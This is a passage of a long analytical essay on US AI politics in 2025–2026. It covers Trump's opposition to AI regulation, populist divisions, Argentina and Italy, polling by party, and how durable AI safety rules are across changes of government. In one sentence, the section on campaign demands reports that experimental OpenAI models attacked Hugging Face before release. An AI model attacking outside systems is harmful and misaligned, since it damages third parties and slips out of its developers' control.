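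He and other officials also think that audits and reports to company boards can themselves constrain companies, because securities law punishes those that mislead investors. A company risks a lawsuit if it tells shareholders its models are under control when its auditor has written the opposite. But securities law protects investors' money, so it does little for a hospital whose computers go down unless the company's share price also falls.

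The administration's oldest argument is that companies that ask for rules may be seeking an advantage, a concern economists have long taken seriously. A large company can afford lawyers and testing teams that a start-up cannot, so rules can protect it from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI did favor the testing system that Trump shelved. In September, however, Trump argued almost the opposite when he asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", although rules that enrich companies by excluding rivals would not also bankrupt them. The accord is also an odd response to the concern that large companies will shape rules in their own favor, since six of the largest AI companies agreed to meet regularly and set the safety standards themselves. An exemption for small developers would address the problem more directly.

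### Is populism the explanation?

Industry influence explains the events of May 21 better than populism does. Trump changed his mind after calls from people with money at stake. But the industry was divided. Two leading AI companies supported the order he postponed, and in September he refused a request for oversight from the heads of three. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the executive who stood by him then. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the leading AI companies and would lose sales if they slowed down. Influence may explain why the administration acted when it did, but not why it listened to some billionaires and insulted others.

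Free-market belief, part of the host ideology of many right-wing populists, fits the orders of 2025. Almost any Republican president might have revoked Biden's order. It fits the government's other actions less well, because a government committed to free markets would not normally tell a company how many customers may use its product, or label the company a security risk for turning down a contract term.

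Officials most often cite rivalry with China as their reason for opposing AI regulation, but Biden's administration was also concerned about China and still required companies to report safety tests. Sacks, one of the strongest opponents of regulation, wanted to loosen the limits on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that Chinese companies should depend on American technology. He may be right, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the view that a few weeks of testing could make the United States lose the AI race.

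Populism best explains Trump's language about AI. His strategy is populist too, but the substance of his policy hardly is. Basu describes him as having found "an elite 'expert' class telling him no", and his talk of traitors, hoaxes and himself as the sole guardrail belongs to a style he has used for years. Yet under the definition based on ideas, a populist should do what ordinary people want, and they seem to want more oversight. A poll that Kahn cites found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for regulation, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but other polls also show that most Republicans are worried about AI. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for compulsory testing in the week that he postponed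 voluntary testing.

Non-populist governments also moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain's Labour government joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and a few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but it did not call the danger a hoax. This comparison suggests that a non-populist government could have adopted Washington's 2025 policy but probably would not have published the posts of September 2026. Panizza and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about COVID-19. The record of one administration cannot prove this about AI, and nobody knows what another Republican president would have done after Mythos.

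### Argentina and Italy

Populist leaders talk about AI differently, which suggests that populism alone does not determine how governments handle it. Javier Milei of Argentina, whom many scholars call a populist because he campaigned against a corrupt political "caste", sounds much like Trump on AI, but Giorgia Meloni of Italy, whose party the PopuList includes, does not.

Milei is a radical believer in free markets, and his government's official documents treat AI mainly as an opportunity. A 2024 law offers 30 years of stable taxes and rules to investments of at least $200 million in technology, energy and several other industries. In December 2024, Milei presented a plan for new nuclear power, partly to supply the electricity that AI would need. Despite Milei's dislike of the state, his security ministry created a unit in July 2024 to use AI for police work. Its tasks include analyzing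 past crimes to predict future ones. Many researchers warn against this because the data record where police have looked for crime as well as where it happened.

By contrast, Italy under Meloni adopted the European Union's first broad national AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. It requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, reserves judicial decisions for human judges, and punishes harmful deepfakes with one to five years in prison. It also allows up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technologies. Meloni had told the United Nations in 2023 that AI must not become a zone without rules, and in 2024 she invited Pope Francis to address the G7 leaders about AI.

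Giorgia Meloni's nationalism has strong Catholic themes, which make it easy to present AI as a threat to children, work and human dignity. But she also had less freedom than Trump or Milei, because the EU's AI Act binds Italy whoever governs it. She did not simply defer to experts, either. Italy's AI law gives supervision to two agencies close to the government, although critics wanted an independent authority, and it contains little about loss of control over AI.

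At the Paris summit, which Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-hosted, Italy and India signed the declaration that the United States rejected. Populist governments therefore have no common position on AI. Trump and Milei both trust markets and want to attract AI companies, which may explain their similarities better than populism does.

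## Populists who take up the warnings about AI

Some of the strongest opposition to Trump's AI policy comes from his own movement. In 2025 his administration favored a ban on state AI laws, and populist Republicans helped defeat it. In 2026 many of his allies asked for mandatory tests of powerful models. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a halt to data center construction. These critics are as hostile to elites as Trump is, but they count the AI companies among the elites.

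### Why AI divides populists

AI fits a populist story unusually well because a few billionaires build it, expect to profit from it and predict that it will replace many workers. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold this view think billionaires are forcing AI on a public that never asked for it, and they care little whether a chatbot is useful.

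The billionaires behind AI companies are also among the loudest people warning about AI. Oil companies, by contrast, spent decades casting doubt on warnings about their product, so they were easy to tell apart from climate scientists. When an AI executive says his own product could kill everyone, a populist has to decide how to interpret the warning.

Sanders and the investor Roger McNamee blame the same AI companies, but Sanders passes on the experts' warning about AI while McNamee rejects it. Sanders treats the warning as a confession, and made a widely watched video largely from clips of AI executives describing the dangers. McNamee treats it as advertising. Interviewed by Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, he argues that companies talk about extinction because they need to look revolutionary to raise trillions of dollars. He thinks software that applies statistics to old data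 could endanger humanity only by causing mass unemployment and then a revolution.

Most Americans seem closer to Sanders. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. People can believe the warning without trusting the AI leaders who give it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

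Anger at AI companies does not extend to experts in general. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, and AI companies got 21%.

Populists, especially on the right, also disagree because they combine populism with different ideologies. In *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI*, Wright and Fenster (2025) trace the Republican split to an old tension between free-market libertarians and conservatives who value tradition and distrust rapid change. The split deepened in 2024, when technology investors such as David Sacks joined Trump's coalition.

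### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included a little-noticed provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman and then a prominent Trump supporter, said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

The opposition that formed before the Senate vote included Bernie Sanders, labor unions, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, joined 16 other Republican governors in writing to congressional leaders. They supported the bill and American dominance in AI but opposed a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

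Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the ban, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and allowed some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the ban, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

The vote makes the victory look bigger than it was. Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realized the ban lacked the votes. Even Cruz then voted to remove it. Other senators objected mainly to Washington overruling the states, an objection that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that by November the ban was back on the agenda and Republicans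 were openly split over it. Trump issued his order against state AI laws the next month.

### Children and religion

Many conservatives became concerned about AI because of their children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the ban because it would have undone a law Texas had just passed to protect children from AI, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, wants regulation to stay light but says "we don't beta-test on our kids".

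In September 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, told senators that a chatbot made by OpenAI, which they are suing, had encouraged him. Parents can speak about such harm with an authority that computer scientists lack. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented "Big Tech". He wanted the president to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement instead.

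The religious argument starts from the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them, according to Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI. Joe Allen, who covers technology for Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to create something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 took a milder position, saying they did not want AI to slow down, only to accelerate responsibly.

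These arguments bring in people researchers would never have reached, but they differ from the researchers' own. Someone who worries about losing control of AI would be relieved if engineers found a reliable way to control it. Allen presumably would not be, since he objects to the attempt itself. A company could also make its chatbot much safer for teenagers without learning how to control a more powerful model.

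### The letter from Trump's allies

In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and the activist Amy Kremer, signed a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes the letter's main request, "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. The signers wanted the government to treat these systems as seriously as nuclear power and aviation.

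The letter is populist in the ordinary sense. It objects to "unelected elites", meaning the heads of AI companies, who experiment on the public. It also praises Trump's leadership, so the signers could disagree with him and still sound loyal. Yet the remedy relies on experts, because somebody has to work out whether a model can help design a bioweapon, and few voters could check the answer. The Canadian Social Credit movement wanted a similar division of labor between the people and experts.

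Trump did not do what the letter asked, and his June order kept testing voluntary. Still, the signers' views had changed a lot. Bannon, who had spent over a year warning mainly about jobs, now wanted the government to be able to block an AI model. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) described "an AI safety movement within MAGA" that might overtake the pro-technology camp in the White House.

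### The campaign against data centers

In the spring of 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Data centers house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. The bill would ban new ones nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices.

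In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim calls the bill poorly thought out. The bill does not define "safe" or "effective". It would restrict exports to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, but it has no plan for an international treaty. It has almost no chance of becoming law. Its sponsors presumably know this, but a bill can still be useful as a statement of what they want.

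Voters had a more direct say on November 3, when local ballot measures proposed restrictions on data centers. A year earlier, in November 2025, Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, according to Weigel, though the party did well in general that month. Several of those candidates wanted companies to pay more for the energy their data centers use.

*Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a national New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters in which 61% opposed building data centers to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. These figures are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the opposition is a Democratic hoax. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the companies had dug their own grave.

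A ban on data centers is a crude way to make AI safer, because companies can build elsewhere and the existing centers keep running. But jasmi.news argues that critics who point this out overlook how little leverage most people have. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it builds, so they use the leverage they do have, such as their town's power to refuse a building permit.

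### What survives of the experts' message

Researchers worried about loss of control have made several public requests, which Wright and Fenster summarize. In March 2023 they asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful language models. Two months later they asked governments to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. In October 2025 they asked that no one build superintelligence until people could be confident it would be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed the 2025 statement, and so did Bannon and Allen.

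| Who | What they ask for | Dangers they stress | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' 2025 statement | No superintelligence until it is safe | AI that people cannot control | Direct, if governments can enforce it |
| Trump allies' letter | Compulsory testing and approval before release | Bioweapons, hacking, market manipulation | Partial |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | No new data centers until new laws pass | Jobs, electricity prices and, for Sanders, extinction | Slows the growth of American computing power |
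| Local ballot measures | Limits on data centers in one place | Electricity bills and other local costs | Almost none |
| Child-safety campaigners | State rules for chatbots | Harm to young users | Little |

All of these campaigns say that AI is dangerous and that companies should not decide alone, but they mostly drop the concern about losing control of AI. The letter from Trump's allies names three dangers, all involving what a person might use a model to do. Approval before release would also have come too late for the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had not released them. A rule aimed at loss of control has to cover models while the company is still training and testing them.

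This loss partly reflects what people fear. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans surveyed were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse may be the larger danger, and if so, the letter's request is roughly right.

### Is catastrophic risk a junior partner?

Hashim argues that people who worry mainly about catastrophe are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He cites Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics, who points out that environmental and labor groups have more lobbyists and voters behind them, so they will win when the partners' aims conflict. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the data center bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. If she succeeds Sanders as leader of the populist left, as Hashim expects,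 extinction could disappear from the movement's speeches.

Surveys from before the autumn support Hashim. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Interest has since grown. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, though 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

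In a comment replying to Hashim's article, a reader who publishes the journal *One Thousand Means* argued that most people who oppose AI want cheap electricity and to keep their jobs, and that neither demand conflicts with preventing a catastrophe. The reader thinks trust is missing, and that Sanders can supply it because nobody suspects him of promoting the technology industry when he talks about extinction, and because he takes complaints about data centers seriously. The reader also thinks campaign spending by OpenAI and Anthropic destroys that trust. Hashim accepts part of this argument. He calls the coalition's foundations shaky but thinks populism may be the only way to get the most serious risks onto the agenda.

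Populists and AI safety groups have past differences to overcome. A jasmi.news writer remembers raising jobs with AI safety researchers in early 2025 and hearing that they did not worry much about short-term harms. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

Whether trust is enough depends on how often the partners' demands conflict. Suppose Congress proposed a bill that required testing of frontier models but overrode all state AI laws. Someone afraid of extinction might accept it, while Paxton would lose the child-protection law she had fought for. Similarly, if a company offered to build its own power plant for a data center and recycle the water, many local opponents would be satisfied, but the models running there would be as dangerous as before. Bannon and Sanders show that populist leaders can come to take the gravest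 warnings seriously, but they are two people, and most of their followers joined for other reasons.

### Has opinion split by party?

For several years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. Wright and Fenster note that Republican concern fell after Trump went from sharing voters' anxieties about AI to promoting it. We would expect this if his supporters were following his lead, though Wright and Fenster also think his optimism has spread less than it might have.

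Ideally, the same pollster would have asked the same question just before and just after his "hoax" posts of September 14, 2026, to show whether they changed anything. The closest match is a question about how fast AI is developing. YouGov (2026) asked versions of it three times before the posts, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll taken ten to fourteen days after them.

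| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9–11 | YouGov | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| July 25–27 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap between the parties more than quadrupled between June and September, but most of the Republican decline came well before Trump's posts about robots in the streets. Republicans fell by ten points between early June and late July, and were only two points lower after the posts, which is within the margin of error. Democrats rose by eight points, perhaps because they were reacting against Trump or because they had heard about the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay. Part of the change may also come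 from switching pollsters. The posts might have had a brief effect that faded before September 24, as the effect of Trump's "LIBERATE" tweets did in 2020.

How much the parties differ depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey taken from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But in *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on the two days after the posts, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 42% were not sure, an unusual amount of doubt given that 77% approved of his overall performance.

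The two parties' voters differ modestly on whether AI could cause human extinction. The Politico poll that Landymore describes, published on September 16, found that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that it could were evenly split between the two groups. The groups differed more on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored.

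Support for a pause also depends on how pollsters word the question. In the Politico poll, 48% of all respondents agreed with a pause. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, including slowing down, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Support for regulation crosses party lines. In Navigator Research's October survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more of it. Navigator is a progressive group, but other pollsters have found similar results. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both parties said the government had done too little. The AP-NORC poll also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. However, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing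 too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more about competing with China.

Neither party has a consistent lead yet in voters' trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in mid-September, and a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost tied, and 39% of adults trusted neither.

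Opinion on AI has therefore not split along party lines as it did on climate change. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, and no question about AI shows a gap close to those 55 points. But the climate gap took years to develop. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so.

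The movement in 2026 was in the same direction, and Republicans may keep following their president. So far, though, they are hearing conflicting messages about AI. Trump calls the danger a hoax, while Bannon, Hawley and several Republican governors ask for rules. On climate, few Republican leaders were still pressing for action by the time most of their voters had formed a view.

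## Which safety rules survive a change of government

Biden's order that AI developers share their safety test results lasted less than 15 months, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. The government's AI testing center continued after the order ended and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release.

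Regulatory durability is the degree to which a rule stays in force and is still enforced after the government that made it loses power. It matters especially for AI because the danger may last for decades, while a government that takes it seriously may be in office for only four years.

### One rule in six legal forms

Suppose a government wants outside experts to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before its release. In the United States, this rule could take six legal forms, and a later government that opposed it would have to undo each one differently.

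| Form | Who can undo it | How, and how fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Any company that signed it, or the president | The company stops cooperating or officials stop asking; a day | Working relationships and test methods |
| Executive order | The president | A new order; a day | Offices, and whatever the order has already caused |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | A proposal, public comments and a reasoned final rule; usually a year or more | The law that authorized the rule |
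| Federal statute | Congress and the president, or a court | Votes in both houses and a signature; often many years | Little, unless companies choose to keep testing |
| State law | The state's legislature, Congress or a court | One legislative session, or a federal statute that overrides it | Similar laws in other states |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | Written notice and a waiting period, often a year | Other countries' obligations |

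A voluntary accord can cover testing that no law requires, but companies can legally leave it. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it can have them offer companies a test, but it can hardly force companies to take one unless a statute already gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

Some effects of an executive order outlast it. In 2015 Obama had the Pentagon recall tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped most of the equipment. An order requiring tests of AI models would leave less behind, mainly people who know how to run the tests, and a new government can dismiss them.

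An agency that wants to withdraw a rule must give reasons that a court will accept, which is why repealing the endangerment finding took Trump's administration over a year. Recent rules are easier to remove because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets simple majorities in both houses and the president cancel a rule within about 60 congressional working days. The agency may not then issue a similar rule without a new law. A testing rule completed in a president's last months is therefore much easier for the next government to remove than one completed two years earlier.

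Congress usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to repeal a statute, because a minority can block most bills. Tax and spending measures can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A law that requires testing is therefore harder to repeal than one that funds it.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* explains that an executive order cannot void a state law, though the federal government can challenge the law in court or threaten the state's funding. A single large state's law can also affect the whole country, since few AI companies would give up their customers in California.

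How well a statute protects a safety rule depends on the country. In Hungary, Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament for most of the years after 2010 and could amend the constitution alone, so putting a rule in a statute gave it little extra protection.

### The American exits from the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, even though a treaty sounds like the strongest of the six forms. Obama joined the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but countries could not give notice in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in 30 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time the exit took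 one year.

The Paris Agreement's waiting period delayed the first American exit by more than three years. Trump's officials did not have to cut emissions in the meantime, because the agreement let each country set its own target and had no penalty for missing it. The agreement stayed in force after the exits, and its other members still had to report their emissions. A treaty on AI testing might similarly keep other governments testing after an American exit, unless they feared falling behind.

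A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but that approval does not clearly protect it from withdrawal by a later president. In January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Leaving the convention could make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to the convention's members.

### How long orders and programs last

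In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and what shortens its life. She found that how long an order lasts depends on features fixed at signing and on the political climate afterward.

A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, counts amended and superseded executive orders as well as revoked ones. Presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted more than once. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump 11 of Obama's. Presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced an opposing Congress or strong public disapproval.

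The 31% figure is a poor guide to whether a disputed safety rule will survive. Many orders are routine, and in 1986 Ronald Reagan canceled more than 360 old ones at once, mostly because they were obsolete. Disputed orders can fare much worse. Since 1993, every president who took over from the other party has revoked or restored the policy that denies American aid to foreign groups that provide abortions. Orders that do something physical, such as moving equipment or setting land aside, also last longer. Presidents have revoked about 21% of such orders issued since 1937, compared with 30% of the others.

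Programs created by Congress are harder to end, but *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress commonly restructures or ends them, and is most likely to do so when its party makeup differs a lot from that of the Congress that created them. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized the study's rates in a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, 34 to 40% of programs would change or end within ten years, but only about 10% would end outright. Programs that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

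In the same interview, Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported. But Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), cite a finding that laws passed when one party controls the government are more likely to keep their original form than laws passed under divided government. A compromise may be safer from repeal but more open to amendment, perhaps because both sides dislike parts of it.

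### Surviving several changes of government

If a rule has a probability *s* of surviving each hostile change of government, its probability of surviving *n* of them is *sⁿ*. The figures in this table are assumptions.

| Form | Survives one change | Survives three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 50% | 12.5% |
| Agency rule | 70% | 34% |
| Statute | 90% | 73% |
| Statute, in force and also enforced | 63% | 25% |

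The last row assumes that a hostile government that keeps the statute enforces it 70% of the time, so the chance that a hostile government both keeps and enforces it is 63% (90% of 70%). With these numbers, the statute is more likely than not to remain on the books through three hostile governments, but much less likely to be enforced under all of them. An unenforced statute is still better than a repealed one, because a friendlier government can start enforcing it again immediately.

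The calculation assumes that a rule has the same chance of surviving each change of government. But a rule that survives one hostile government has probably gained defenders, so it should be more likely to survive later ones. This would fit the finding that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade.

### Do beneficiaries protect a rule?

Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they change who has power and what people want from the government. One of his examples is airline deregulation. Kelman recounts in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that Congress abolished the agency that had defended the old system, some of the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new airlines invested in new routes. By then, few people with influence wanted the old rules back.

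According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, protests by older Americans led Congress to repeal a 1988 expansion of Medicare. The law made them pay higher premiums immediately for benefits that would come later.

The clean energy tax credits in Biden's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 are a good test of the claim that a law's beneficiaries protect it. Companies had announced billions of dollars of investment because of the credits, much of it in districts that elected Republicans. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. But that July, nearly all of the signers voted for Trump's budget law, which cut many of the credits but treated some much better than others.

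| Credit | Main beneficiaries | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Buyers and carmakers | Ended after less than three months |
| Home solar panels | Homeowners and installers | Ended after six months |
| Wind and solar farms | Developers and landowners | Projects had to start within a year or be running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear power and grid batteries | Utilities and manufacturers | Mostly kept into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese suppliers |
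| Carbon capture | Oil, gas and industrial companies | Kept, and raised for some uses |

The same Congress decided on all of these credits at once, so a change of government cannot explain why some fared better than others. Credits for scattered consumers fared worst, and those for large companies with long-term investments generally did best. But Republicans also liked nuclear power and carbon capture more than electric cars and wind farms, so ideology could explain much of this pattern. The law was also less than three years old, and no Republican in Congress had voted for it.

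Beneficiaries seem to have influenced which credits Congress cut and how quickly, but they could not prevent the cuts. They were competing with a much larger group who wanted the budget law's other tax cuts, which ending the credits helped pay for. Stuart Kasdin, whose research was also featured in the Niskanen Center's program, found that programs in the tax code tend to survive better than others. The clean energy credits are an exception, and their place in the tax code made them easier to repeal because Congress could use reconciliation.

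A testing rule for AI is even harder to sustain. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise governments to check before passing a policy whether it will build support or undermine itself. In the interview, Patashnik said one warning sign is that the benefits are spread thinly over many people while the losses are concentrated on a few. A testing rule fits this almost exactly, since a handful of companies bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

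Some groups would notice if testing ended, though. Trump's June 2026 order encourages officials to give rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities access to AI tools that find flaws in their computers. If testing regularly brought these institutions warnings and repairs, they would have a reason to defend it. Auditors would also have a reason if the law required companies to hire them, but they would be paid even if the tests no longer found anything useful.

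### Rules that stay on the books but stop working

Opponents who cannot repeal a law can weaken it in other ways. Patashnik and Zelizer mention denying a program money and passing new measures that leave the old law without effect. Officials can also decline to enforce the law.

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, because officials had warned that China could use the app to spy on or influence Americans. Large majorities of both parties voted for the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. On January 20, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He kept extending the delay until a deal closed a year later, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. The law therefore had little force for a year, because almost nobody outside the executive branch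 could enforce it.

Congress can openly weaken a rule without repealing it. The budget law of July 2025 left fuel economy standards for cars in place but cut the fine for missing them to zero. Brazil's forest law also remained in force under Bolsonaro, but inspectors issued fewer fines.

Anyone who wants to know whether a rule still works should check how many inspections and fines there have been, whether the agency has staff, and whether required reports still appear. A law is harder to neglect if someone outside the government can enforce it. Congress could let state attorneys general or injured people sue a company that skipped a required test. It could also require the company to publish the results by a fixed date, so that a missing report would be obvious. Companies may also have to defend themselves against weak lawsuits, however.

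### State AI laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but the law doesn't let the state stop the release. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Addicting Info.

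New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The version the legislature first passed also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated its removal. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers later passed, almost unanimously, a bill that adds an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans.

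Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws seems to have discouraged few state legislators. A privacy group told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans had sponsored some of them. In June the AP saw no sign that the White House had sued over a state AI law or withheld money. However, Addicting Info says the Justice Department joined a lawsuit in April by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

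Colorado's legislature replaced that law with a narrower one in May. Industry had heavily criticized the original since 2024, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. No court ruling or act of Congress forced the state to withdraw the law, which Trump had singled out in his order.

The larger threat to state laws is preemption, in which a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. The Senate rejected preemption in 2025, but in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the bill could have overridden the frontier laws of all three states. But it would also have written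 the federal testing center into law, so a later commerce secretary could not have abolished it by memo.

The draft drew strong criticism from both parties. On July 23 the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill would require risk-management plans, independent assessments and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, praised it for setting uniform standards in place of a patchwork of rules from 50 states (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

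Having similar laws in three states is less of a safeguard than it seems, because Congress could override all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each law has an 80% chance of surviving its own legislature over ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is then over 99%. If there is also a 30% chance that Congress overrides all three, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 69%.

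### What a Democratic Congress changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they gained at least seven Senate seats, which gives them at least 54. From January 2027 they can investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending, but they cannot cancel an executive order by themselves.

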